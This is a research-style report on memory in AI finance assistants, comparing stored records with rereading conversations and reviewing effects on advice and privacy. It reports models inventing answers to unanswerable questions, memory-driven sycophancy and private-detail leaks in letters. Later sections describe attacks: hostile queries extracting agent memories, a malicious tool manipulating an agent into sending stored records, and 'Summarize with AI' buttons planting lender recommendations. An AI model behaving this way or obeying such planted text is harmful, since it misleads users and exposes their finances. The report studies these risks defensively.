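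For comparison, the researchers gave a model the 27 messages most similar to each question, about as many as TrackMem supplies. Those messages contained 82% of the necessary evidence, against 80% for TrackMem. On questions about revised figures, however, the model answered 70.2% correctly with the similar messages and 86.5% with TrackMem. It had the right messages in both cases, but the similar messages came with nothing to show which figure was current. The same problem would arise if a couple's conversations mentioned her pay, his pay, their combined pay and a salary that a recruiter had offered.

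Some attributions have no basis. FinLoCoMo includes 73 questions that the conversations don't answer, so the model should decline to answer them. With the stronger of the two models used, TrackMem answered 41% of them anyway, and full-context reading answered 48%. If one partner asked, "When did we agree to lend my brother $2,000?", an agent with this weakness might give a date even though the couple had never agreed to the loan. That answer could start an argument, and it would be hard to refute without the original messages.

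Wrong dates tend to do less harm. In FinLifeBench, about a third of the events that models linked to the wrong conversation were linked to a later conversation about the same event. If an agent made this mistake and dated the couple's pay cut two months late, the main risk would be to a benefit claim that depends on when their income fell.

### Does a record beat rereading?

FinLoCoMo comes closest so far to directly comparing a stored record with the whole conversation in finance. Of its 765 questions, 301 target situations in which memory systems tend to fail. Cheung and colleagues had two models answer the questions, once from TrackMem's record and once from the whole conversation. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and fast, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which reasons before it answers.

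| Question type | Questions | Gemini with TrackMem | Gemini with full text | Nemotron with TrackMem | Nemotron with full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value of a revised figure | 64 | 86.5% | 82.0% | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| What led to a change of view | 50 | 61.5% | 63.0% | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| Applying a rule stated earlier | 148 | 79.1% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 81.8% |
| Separate opinions on one investment | 39 | 68.4% | 63.5% | 74.4% | 70.5% |
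| All | 301 | 76.4% | 73.6% | 77.4% | 80.1% |

On questions about revised figures, MemGPT was the strongest rival memory system, scoring 73.4% when Gemini answered, 13 points behind TrackMem. With Nemotron, the gap shrank to four points. Full-context reading still scored higher overall with Nemotron, 80.1% to TrackMem's 77.4%. TrackMem kept a small lead on revised figures, but these make up only about a fifth of the 301 questions, and it did worse on rules and changes of view, which account for 198. The reasons for a change of view are often spread over many messages, so a selection of messages can easily leave one out. A model given the full text has all of them but needs some reasoning ability to put them together.

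A-Mem, a memory system that stores linked notes, did slightly better than TrackMem on rules with Gemini and three points better with Nemotron. This is a little disappointing as evidence for a maintained record, since TrackMem supplies every standing rule with every question.

None of these leads is very secure. Nemotron's overall advantage with the full text comes to about eight questions. If the two methods gave different results on one question in five, which is an assumption, the standard error of the difference would be:

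√(0.2 ÷ 301) = 0.026, or 2.6 points

A gap of 2.7 points could then easily be chance. The researchers also chose TrackMem's settings using the same questions they tested it on, while its rivals ran with default settings, which favours TrackMem. But they kept only questions that a model had already answered correctly from the full conversation, which favours full-context reading.

The conversations are also short, averaging about 10,400 tokens, a ninth the length of the couple's two years of bank transactions. They are about portfolios, whereas a household's history would be longer and contain more small talk, and most of its important numbers would also appear in the bank data.

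The record seems to help newer models less, at least for short histories. Peng used a 419-message conversation between two friends, about 29,000 tokens long. With GPT-4o-mini, answering from Mem0's record was more accurate than reading the full conversation (78% vs. 74%), but with the newer GPT-6 Luna it was less accurate (80% vs. 92%). Most of Luna's gap came from questions about dates and times, where it answered 57% correctly from the record and 95% from the full text. With Claude Opus 5.5, the two methods tied at 95%, although building the record had cost more than reading the full conversation all 152 times.

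Peng also tried a compromise in which the model uses its own tools to search the original conversation, as coding agents search code. Three such agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 scored 97% to 99%. Most of their lead came from photo captions that the other methods didn't receive. On the 88 questions that didn't involve photos, the agents, Mem0 and full-context reading all scored 99% or 100%. The study covers one conversation with one run per method, so small differences mean little, but it suggests that a strong model can find what it needs in a short history that nobody has organised.

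FinLifeBench suggests the opposite for long histories, where models that reread everything missed more than half the events. But those were older models at low reasoning settings, and Lee and colleagues didn't test any memory system on the same task. A maintained record might have done better on those 300 conversations, but it could equally have left out even more.

### A test that would settle it

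A decisive test would give every method the same households and the same answering model. It would need several years of bank data and conversations for each household, with the true dates when pay, debts, rules and plans changed. None of the benchmarks above includes a bank feed, so none tests whether an agent would notice the smaller deposits in August. Volunteers could supply some of the histories, and researchers could invent the rest.

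The methods to compare, each with access to current bank data, are:

- a maintained record with dates and earlier values
- full-context reading of all the conversations
- a search of the original conversations, with tools that the model controls
- a short record that holds only what a family's recurring questions require

The researchers should ask about each change at three points: after it has happened but before anyone mentions it, soon after the first mention, and a year later. At each point they could use the three kinds of question from *STALE*, along with questions about earlier values and questions that have no answer. They should score the results in dollars or months as well as percentages, because a $20 error in the grocery budget matters less than telling a couple they can buy a car five months before they can afford it. They should also sort each wrong answer into one of the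 four categories of error.

The researchers could find out where an error began by supplying the correct entries in some runs, as Tao and colleagues did, and by having one model read another's record, as in Peng's experiment. Developers should choose their settings using a separate group of households. Every method should run several times, because FinLifeBench suggests a second reading can give a different answer.

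The test would have to be much bigger than FinLoCoMo. A standard approximation for the number of questions is:

n = 7.84 × d ÷ δ²

Here d is the share of questions on which one method is right and the other wrong, and δ is the difference in accuracy that the test should detect. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With d at 0.2 and δ at 0.03, n is about 1,700. Results on questions about the same family tend to be correlated, so the test would need more questions than this, and they should come from at least a few hundred families.

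If full-context reading or search were as accurate after five years as after six months, a maintained record's only advantages would be cost and speed. If their accuracy fell as the history grew while the record's held steady, the record would be worth maintaining. The FinLoCoMo results make a mixed outcome seem more likely, with the record better for current figures and the original conversations better for the reasons behind a decision. An agent could then keep a short list of dated figures and rules, and search the conversations when someone asks why a decision was made.

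## Whether remembering the user improves financial advice

Even a complete, current record can lead to bad advice. An agent may remember that a family dislikes debt and so never mention a loan that would save them money. Few trials have measured whether remembering the user improves financial advice, and most of those concern investments rather than household budgets.

### What OpenAI's benchmark measured

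When OpenAI launched its finance feature in May, it published scores from an internal benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks. More than 50 finance professionals graded ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI combined quality and accuracy into a score out of 100. GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default model at the time, scored 79, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. PPC Land (2026) lists the other scores as 76.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, 65.1 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 59.4 for GPT-5.3 Instant.

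The 14-point gap between the benchmark scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant suggests that extra reasoning helps with money questions. But OpenAI gave no scores for the same model with and without financial memories, or with and without linked accounts, so the benchmark can't show how much memories or linked accounts help.

### A correct profile helps, a wrong one may not

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing memory itself. Sixty-four people recruited at a university each played an investor from a short written description, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends. An adviser built on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, interviewed the participant and wrote a profile of the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed four stocks with the adviser and ranked them. A finance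 expert had already scored each stock by how many of the investor's three preferences it met.

The adviser identified 70% of the preferences correctly, compared with 85% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. Most of the gap came from one investor, a risk-taker looking for undervalued companies, for whom the adviser got 53% right and the expert 89%. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks. The model also sometimes replaced what a participant had said with an invented preference, especially when the participant seemed unsure.

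To measure the advice, the researchers compared each participant's ranking with the expert's, using Spearman's rank correlation. For four stocks without ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) ÷ 10

where d is the difference between a stock's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and swapping two neighbouring stocks gives 0.8.

| Adviser | Average correlation with the expert |
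|---|---|
| No profile | 0.110 |
| Profile, all participants | 0.310 |
| Profile more than half right | 0.481 |
| Profile half right or worse | −0.228 |

These averages cover 29 participants and imply that 22 of them had a mostly correct profile. Only that group did significantly better than with no profile. The negative figure probably overstates the harm from a wrong profile, because the wrong profiles weren't randomly assigned. A participant who confuses growth with value may give the adviser bad answers and would also rank the stocks badly without its help.

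The participants couldn't tell which adviser was better. On a seven-point scale, they rated the adviser's competence at 5.69 both with and without a profile, and its understanding of their needs at 5.72 with a profile and 5.76 without one. In a parallel comparison of personalities, they were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one (5.46 against 4.89), although the extroverted adviser led to worse rankings (0.12 against 0.26). A family's satisfaction with its assistant is therefore poor evidence that the advice is good.

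#### More persuasive without being better

The model in that study is weak by today's standards, and the participants were playing a role. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) used GPT-5.4 and 240 American investors who answered as themselves. Participants ranked three anonymised drug companies, discussed them with the AI and ranked them again. The researchers gave the AI a ranking to defend, rotating through all six possible orders, so its recommendation did not depend on what suited the participant.

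For half the participants, the AI connected its arguments to their age, job, income, household and values, but used the same evidence about the companies as with everyone else. In this group 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking were about double (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Participants noticed the tailoring and reported being more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as detectably more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. However, when participants rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, both groups moved towards the AI's favourite by about the same amount.

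The personal details, which here came from a questionnaire, made an arbitrary recommendation more persuasive. A financial memory would contain much the same facts. The added persuasiveness could help a couple stick to a sound nine-month savings plan, but it would work equally well for a bad plan.

### Memory can make a model more agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *PersistBench* (2026) describes a form caused by memory, in which the user's stored beliefs or traits influence answers that should be neutral and factual.

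The best evidence from real users comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts. Reddit users had judged the original versions and decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history. The researchers counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was in the wrong.

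| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

Three of the five models became much more agreeable when given a profile of the user than when given the conversations it was drawn from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts. Some of the increase may also have nothing to do with the user, since Llama became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini nine, after reading conversations that contained no personal details.

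The newest model in the study was GPT-5.1, and later work suggests that the problem persists in newer models. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then gave models a multiple-choice question on the same subject. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. On science and medicine, GPT-5.2 switched 1.1% of the time when it read the full conversation and 2.6% to 3.7% of the time with three commercial memory systems. On moral dilemmas, it switched 5.7% of the time with the full conversation and 18% to 41% with the memory systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched on 1.6% of the moral dilemmas with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0.

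Whether a card charges interest after a minimum payment is a factual question, so a good model would probably give the same answer regardless of the couple's recorded views. Whether to lend a brother $2,000 is closer to a moral dilemma, and those views could change the answer considerably.

The memory in these tests accurately recorded the user's belief but left out the assistant's reply. If one partner writes that paying the minimum stops a card from charging interest, and the assistant explains that it doesn't, a system that extracts facts only from the user's messages will store the mistake without the correction. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's extracted facts with summaries that preserved both sides of the conversation, GPT-5.2's sycophancy on moral dilemmas fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and its score on a general memory test rose slightly. Remembering the user's view can also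 help. When the user had been right and the model wrong, it led the model to the correct answer on 38% to 43% of the science questions.

In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues at Writer (2026) had eight models answer questions about company accounts after giving them invented user preferences that pointed to a wrong answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49% when the preferences appeared in the prompt, and to 79% when they came from a memory tool. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 83% to 24% with the prompt and 39% with the memory tool. Irrelevant personal information made little difference to either model.

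GPT-5.2's accuracy had stayed at 87% when a user openly disputed its answer and proposed another, so an unstated preference lowered its accuracy more than open disagreement did. The preference's influence was also harder to spot, because 90% of the wrong answers GPT-5.2 gave with the memory tool didn't acknowledge the preference. A second model that filtered out biased preferences brought GPT-5.2's accuracy with the direct prompt back up to 67%. Zhao and colleagues designed the preferences to mislead, so the drops are larger than an ordinary family should expect.

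### How a true memory leads to bad advice

#### Treating an old preference as a fixed trait

Suppose one partner tells the agent, while discussing a pension, "I'm comfortable with risk," and the agent stores that as a trait. Later the couple ask where to keep their $9,000 of car savings, and the agent suggests a share fund. If shares then fall by 20%, they have $7,200, and at $700 a month they need 12 months to reach $15,000 instead of nine. The partner may still be comfortable with risk in a pension, but the couple need the car money next year, so it has no time to recover.

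*One Size Fits None* (2026) found that a client's stated risk tolerance largely determined the portfolios that language models recommended, while income, age, time horizon and the need for ready cash had little influence. Professional standards require an adviser to assess a client's capacity for risk as well as their willingness to take it. Persistent memory could worsen this imbalance if it preserves the client's stated risk tolerance more reliably than their circumstances.

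A user's traits can also influence advice when the user hasn't stated them as preferences. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that models' recommendations differ with the user's gender, financial literacy and experience of AI, although some of the difference may come from how different users ask. The advice broadly fits life-cycle theory, which describes how people spread spending and saving over their lives. But it doesn't smooth spending well after an income shock such as the couple's pay cut, and remembering the new pay wouldn't by itself fix that.

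#### Applying a remembered fact where it is irrelevant

One partner in a couple asks the agent how much cash her retired mother should keep within reach. The agent answers "$2,000" because it remembers the couple's rule for their own checking account, although the mother has different bills and no wages.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep a memory within its proper scope. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 79% of these questions right when it read the whole conversation, 28% with Mem0's record, and 83% with A-Mem, so the design of the memory system matters a great deal. *OP-Bench* (2026) scored models out of 100 for leaving out irrelevant personal details. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory, when it had no such details to bring up, 78 with simple retrieval, 48 with Mem0, and 38 with a more elaborate system called MemU.

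The problem gets worse when an agent rewrites a user's claim as general guidance. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that agents then reuse this guidance outside the original subject. For example, an agent might record "Store cards are a trap" as "avoid credit", and later discourage a family from comparing mortgages.

Telling the model to be careful helps only on some questions. Xiang and colleagues instructed DeepSeek to use memories only when appropriate. When DeepSeek had the full conversation, this instruction raised its accuracy by 31.6 points on questions where a memory conflicted with evidence. But on questions where it should have used a memory, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points across the systems tested. Asking "Are you sure?" worsened average performance with every system for which the researchers report results.

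#### Endorsing a decision because the user made it

Another hypothetical family has $9,000 in a savings account paying 4% and $3,000 of card debt at 24%. Last year they decided to leave the savings alone, and the agent recorded the decision. They now ask whether their plan still looks sensible. Paying off the card from savings would save them $720 a year in card interest and cost them $120 in savings interest, leaving them $600 better off with $6,000 still in reserve. An agent inclined to agree with them might praise their discipline instead of telling them this.

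The agent should still know about the decision, because the family may have had a good reason for it, such as an insecure job. But it could first work out the cheapest option from the account data, and only then read the recorded decision and explain any difference. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest that a model could detect its own sycophancy by comparing its response with one generated without the user's context.

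### Steering a household towards a product

An agent that stores a family's financial history can identify when they are short of cash and a loan will look attractive. The couple need another $6,000 for their car. Borrowing it over three years at 12% would cost about $199 a month, including $1,174 in total interest, while waiting nine months would cost nothing. Either choice is defensible. If a lender paid the assistant's maker for each new customer, the assistant could cite one partner's exhausting commute and recommend the loan without stating anything false. Rahman and colleagues tested a similar situation, in which an AI was set in advance to favour one of several reasonable options.

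People may act on financial advice from AI without checking it. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by the personal finance company NerdWallet, in which one in five Americans who had followed such advice did so immediately, without asking a follow-up question. Nearly a third said the advice had hurt their finances.

OpenAI earns money from advertising. Its ad pilot began in February 2026, and the ads appear on the Free and Go plans, according to PPC Land. When the finance feature launched in May, the pilot excluded financial services advertisers, and OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether linked account data could affect which ads a user sees. That omission mattered less at the time because only Pro subscribers, who see no ads, had the feature, but it has been rolling out to Free and Go users since October. OpenAI has also described a plan to work with partners such as Intuit so that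 users can go from a credit card recommendation to their odds of approval and then to an application. These arrangements give OpenAI a reason to want ChatGPT to favour products from companies that pay it, though they aren't evidence that ChatGPT does so.

According to Ehsan, Claude currently shows no advertising and makes no paid recommendations, and Anthropic sells no cards, loans or savings products of its own. Many budgeting apps make money by referring users to such products.

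Disclosure alone may not protect users, because the participants in the stock trial recognised the AI's influence and still moved towards its ranking. An outside auditor could test for steering by posing as hundreds of invented households that ask the same question about loans and are identical except that some are running out of money before payday. The auditor would then check whether the products recommended to those households are more expensive, or more profitable for the assistant's maker, than the difference in circumstances justifies.

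### Separating memory from account data

Most existing trials vary something other than memory. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), for instance, gave people AI recommendations for a pension portfolio and varied how aggressive the portfolio was and whether an explanation came with it. To isolate memory, researchers could randomly assign households to four versions of the same assistant. For the couple's car question, the versions would differ like this:

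| | No memory | Correct memory |
|---|---|---|
| **No account data** | Has to ask for every figure | Knows the price, the checking rule and the loan, but needs current pay and savings |
| **Account data** | Answers six months once told the price, because it counts the $2,000 in checking | Answers nine months |

Comparing the columns gives the effect of memory, and comparing the rows gives the effect of account data. The interaction is the difference between the memory effects in the two rows. It shows whether memory helps an agent more when the agent can also see the bank accounts, as the couple's example suggests.

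A fifth group should have account data and no memory, but be asked to type in the facts that memory would have supplied. If these households got advice as good as the households with memory did, memory would be saving them effort rather than improving the model's reasoning. Every version should have the same instruction to personalise, given the doubts about what caused the effect in Jain's study. Some questions should be unrelated to the stored facts, and some should concern past mistakes.

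Financial planners should grade each answer without knowing which version produced it. The researchers should also record what each household does and, six months later, its fees, debts and savings. They should report users' ratings separately, because in both trials of investment advice, differences that changed people's decisions barely affected their ratings.

The interaction determines the size of the trial. With four equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations requires about this many households:

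memory effect: N = 31.4 ÷ d²

interaction: N = 125 ÷ d²

The interaction needs four times as many households because it is a difference between two differences, each based on only half the households. Detecting an effect of 0.37 standard deviations, the size Rahman's trial had an 80% chance of detecting, would take about 230 households for memory alone and about 920 for the interaction, before adding the fifth group.

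## What a stored financial history reveals and how it can leak

Anyone who can read the stored record can learn the same facts about the couple that the agent uses to tell them they can buy a car in nine months. A read-only bank link stops the agent or an intruder from moving the couple's $9,000, but it doesn't keep their finances confidential, because their balances and payment records still leave the bank and other companies store or process copies.

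### What payments reveal

A bank statement lists people and places as well as amounts. A monthly gift to a mosque suggests a religion, and regular payments to a dialysis centre suggest an illness. Lunch at the same café every weekday shows roughly where someone works. Missing entries can reveal as much. If one partner's wages stop and a state benefit starts three weeks later, anyone reading the statement can infer a job loss that the family may not have mentioned to anyone.

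Some of these guesses will be wrong. The donor may simply support the mosque's food bank, and the dialysis may be for a parent. In that case, an agent that stores "user has kidney disease" has created a false medical record, which could do as much damage as a true one if it leaked.

Routine banking conversations also reveal a lot about customers, as FinLifeBench shows when read as a privacy test. Lee and colleagues had reviewers rewrite 180 of the conversations because software had flagged them as nearly stating a life event outright. The models still identified almost half of the events, which include divorce or separation, a death in the family, a health event and becoming a victim of fraud. That is a poor score for a memory, but a customer who only wanted to check a salary payment would probably be surprised that the bank's software could infer so much.

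A stored history can reveal a secret that doesn't appear in any one conversation. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* is a 2026 benchmark of these latent risks, which build up across sessions. For example, one partner might ask about parental leave in March, the price of a bigger car in April and cancelling a gym membership in May. The partner never mentions a pregnancy, but an agent that remembers all three questions could infer one.

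### Four purchases can single out a person

Companies that want to reuse such data often remove the names first. The classic test of that precaution is from 2015. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data contained no names or account numbers, only the shop, the day and the price of each purchase. The researchers picked a few purchases at random from one person's record and counted how many people in the data had made all of them. If only one person had, they treated that person as re-identified. They called the share of such people *unicity*:

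unicity = people whose known purchases match nobody else ÷ all people tested

Four purchases, each known only by shop and day, were enough to single out 90% of the people in the data. In the paper's example, someone knows that Scott went to a certain bakery on 23 September and a certain restaurant on the 24th. Only one record matches both visits, so that person can see all of Scott's other purchases in the data.

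A rough calculation shows why so few purchases are enough. Suppose one person in 1,000 uses a given shop on a given day, and that people choose their shops independently. Of 1.1 million people, about 1,100 would share one of Scott's purchases, about one other person would share two, and probably nobody would share three. Real shoppers' choices aren't independent because neighbours go to the same supermarket on the same Saturday, so identifying someone takes a little more information.

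Knowing the approximate price of each purchase raised the share of people who could be identified by 22% on average. Making the data vaguer gave only limited protection. With shops grouped 350 at a time, dates blurred to 15 days and prices rounded, four purchases identified fewer than 15% of people, but ten identified more than 80%. Women were somewhat easier to identify than men, and high earners were easier to identify than low earners.

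Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, objected to this result. The 1.1 million people in the data were probably only part of the country's population, they argued, so a person who is unique in the data may match someone outside it. They also pointed out that a unique record has no name on it, so an attacker needs a second source that links the purchases to a person, and the dates and prices of small purchases are rarely public. De Montjoye's team couldn't share the card data, for contractual and privacy reasons, so nobody could repeat the experiment. Sánchez and colleagues instead used nearly four million Californian hospital records to show how they would anonymise data properly. De Montjoye and Pentland (2016), in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"*, answered that this substitute "bears no resemblance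 to modern high-dimensional data sets".

The critics are right that uniqueness isn't the same as identification. A stranger would struggle to find four dated purchases by a random person, though an ex-partner, colleague or neighbour wouldn't. An agent's memory also weakens the objection because it can supply the second source needed to identify someone. If one partner complains in a chat that a restaurant charged $96 on Saturday, the restaurant, day and price are stored in an account with that partner's name on it.

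The company already knows whose account the couple's is, so De Montjoye's re-identification result matters for any copy that the company strips of names and keeps for research, product development or sale. Two years of transactions would also give an attacker many more purchases to match than the three months in the study.

### What the family's own words add

Stated context takes up far less space than the transactions, but it turns many of the guesses into facts:

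| Bank data | What the couple told the agent | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| $300 a month to a private person | "We still owe my parents $900" | Who the creditors are and how much remains |
| Pay falls to $4,400 in August | "My hours got cut and I'm worried about the job" | Which partner is vulnerable, and why |
| Checking rarely drops below $2,000 | "We keep at least $2,000 in checking" | How much cash is nearly always there |
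| $300 a month to a nursery | "Our daughter starts nursery next month" | That they have a small child, and where she spends the day |
| Nothing | "Could we afford to lend my brother $2,000?" | That the brother may be short of money |

A fraudster could do more with the information in the last column than with an account balance. For example, they could pose as one partner's parents and ask for the remaining $900 to go to a new account. The message would be convincing because only the family should know that amount.

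Some of the most useful entries in a household's record are also among the most revealing. Storing less, as advocates of data minimisation recommend, would remove the worry about the job and the question about the brother. The loan would have to stay, because without it the agent would answer nine months instead of seven.

### A true memory in the wrong setting

People also ask assistants to write letters, and a letter can include things its recipient doesn't need to know. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting. A user's pay cut is relevant in a letter asking a lender for lower repayments, but not in an email to a nursery about collection times.

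*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on this theory. It uses ten invented people, with an average of 147 remembered facts and about 46 situations each, such as asking a bank officer for a loan. GPT-5 judged which facts each recipient should see, in the role of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The test scored only the facts on which all three roles agreed. In a typical situation, that left about seven facts to share, 84 to withhold and 56 unscored. The tested model received all of the person's facts along with the task and wrote the message, and a second model checked which facts the message revealed.

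The violation rate below is the share of facts that the model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, across all situations and five attempts at each. Completeness is the share of necessary facts that it included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
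| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The failures of GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B included disclosing a suspended nursing licence to a landlord during a lease negotiation, describing an applicant's weight loss in a loan application, and giving an emergency room details of a withheld $3,500 bonus.

A single letter is a small risk. GPT-5 had revealed 0.1% of the facts inappropriately after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. A family that sent one letter a week would reach 40 in about nine months. If every fact had the same 9.6% chance of leaking in each round, five rounds would expose:

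1 − (1 − 0.096)⁵ = 0.40, or 40%

The measured figure is well below that, which suggests that some facts leak again and again while others hardly ever do.

Models were better at choosing the right subject than the right details. In letters to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed, but over five attempts it also revealed 14.3% of those it should have withheld. The couple's agent would probably leave one partner's blood pressure out of a letter to a lender, but it might well mention the brother's request for money, because that is also about money. *PiSAs*, a 2026 benchmark for agents that serve several people, found the same pattern in tests that included GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. Private details that looked relevant to the task were much harder to suppress than unrelated ones.

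When Mireshghallah and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to include only what was strictly necessary, it revealed less private information but also left out more of the facts the recipient needed. A loan application, for example, is useless without the applicant's income. Letting a model reason before answering worked better, at least for one version of Qwen-3, which committed fewer privacy violations with hardly any loss of completeness.

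Training may help more. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that a specially trained small model stayed below 5% violations on the same benchmark after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained version. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start to volunteer remembered details where they don't belong, so a company that tunes a model for its finance assistant should repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

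The *CIMemories* percentages are rough because GPT-5 supplied the labels and was also one of the models tested, and because the profiles are invented. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) warns about benchmarks whose labels come from models. It also reports that the lowest leak rate among the models it compared was 38.3% on PrivacyLens, which tests agents as they carry out tasks.

When an agent sends messages itself, the user has no chance to spot a mistake first. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five commercial assistants in June and July 2026. It used accounts for two invented people with unusual personal details, so any of those details that turned up later must have come from memory. In a demonstration with Gemini, which could send email by itself, stored details, including highly sensitive ones, reached an outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%. The demonstration was a proof of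 concept under conditions designed to expose leaks, so the rate in ordinary correspondence is probably lower. Requiring the user to approve each draft would catch some of these errors, provided the user reads it.

### Hostile questions and hostile add-ons

An outsider can also try to extract the records by asking a question that gets the agent to output the memories it has retrieved instead of using them to answer. The outsider can then ask about other subjects to bring up other memories.

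*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested whether hostile questions could extract earlier user requests from the memory of two agents that ran on GPT-4o, one for hospital records and one for online shopping. Each agent had 200 requests stored. Thirty questions extracted 50 requests (25%) from the hospital agent and 26 (13%) from the shopping agent.

Agents with larger memories leaked more in total but a smaller share of what they stored. The hospital agent leaked 31 requests when it stored 50, and 59 when it stored 500. Keeping a short record therefore limits the total loss, but a successful attacker can still take most of the record. Agents that retrieved more items per question also leaked more. This is a concern for a system like TrackMem, which supplies every standing rule and about 27 messages each time, while the agents in this experiment retrieved only three or four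 items.

Each agent in the experiment kept all its users' requests in a common memory, so an attacker could simply pose as another user. The paper acknowledges that this shared memory is unrealistic. Commercial assistants normally give each account its own memory, which should defeat this version of the attack.

However, separate memories don't protect against a malicious tool. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), the attacker controls a tool that the victim's agent uses, such as a weather service. The agent sends the tool some information with every request, and the tool's replies manipulate the agent into sending stored memories too. The victim's memory held 200 records, which in most tests came from medical conversations.

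| Conditions | Records extracted |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, tool used 200 times | 80% |
| Same, with a filter on the tool's replies | 54% |
| Same, with instructions not to send private data | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, at most 20 direct uses of the tool | 47% |
| Dify and Coze, two commercial agent platforms | 29.5% to 67.5% |

GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and current ones may resist better. But both defences rely on a language model to recognise hostile text, and the attacker's software kept rewording its text until it worked. *Isolated but Exposed* recommends that the platform sort memories by sensitivity and give each tool only the kinds it needs, a limit the model can't override. The weather service would get a town but not the checking rule, while a tax tool would get income but not the note about the brother. The paper argues for this design but doesn't test it. Sorting would be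 the hard part, since the same entry can be harmless for one tool and sensitive for another.

Finance assistants are moving towards more add-ons. According to OpenAI's help page on connected apps, an app's provider may receive relevant memories and the user's approximate location, and handles what it receives under its own terms. A couple who connect a coupon finder to an assistant that knows their debts may therefore be sharing information about those debts with the coupon finder's provider. If a dishonest app requires users to sign in, it can also match each stolen memory to a named person.

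### Planted memories

An attacker can also plant false or hostile content in the memory to affect later answers, which is called memory poisoning. Companies already try this to promote themselves. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies intended to plant a recommendation. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a request already typed in, both to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. A prompt from one financial blog was written to make assistants treat the blog as the go-to source on crypto and finance in future conversations.

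Every case involved a legitimate business. Ready-made software lets any website add such a button. Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that some tricks no longer work on its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft also sells the email security product it recommends for finding these links.

A planted memory like this could cost the couple money even though the assistant's bank link is read-only. Suppose one of them clicks a summary button on a car site, and the assistant stores "QuickDrive is the best lender for car loans" (QuickDrive is an invented company). Months later, they ask about borrowing the remaining $6,000. If they took QuickDrive's loan at 18%, they would pay about $1,809 in interest over three years, $635 more than the $1,174 they would pay at 12% elsewhere.

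Recording where each entry came from is of limited help here, because the typed-in request arrives as the user's own message and the software would label the lender's claim "stated by the user". Asking the user before saving would work better, because "Shall I remember that QuickDrive is the best lender?" would puzzle someone who had asked for a summary. The software could also refuse to save any recommendation of a financial company unless the user typed it. Bank data need similar care because the sender of a payment can often attach a message. The agent should treat that message as information about the payment and never as an instruction.

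Pasted text can end up in memory even when nobody has hostile intent. Jarin and colleagues gave the assistants documents that contained phrases such as "remember" or "save this", followed by an ordinary task. The assistants stored more sensitive details than when the same kind of information came up in normal conversation, by 25% for Copilot, 15% for Claude and 10% for Gemini. If a couple paste in a letter from a debt adviser to get a plain-English version, the assistant could store its contents just because the adviser wrote "please remember to bring your payslips".

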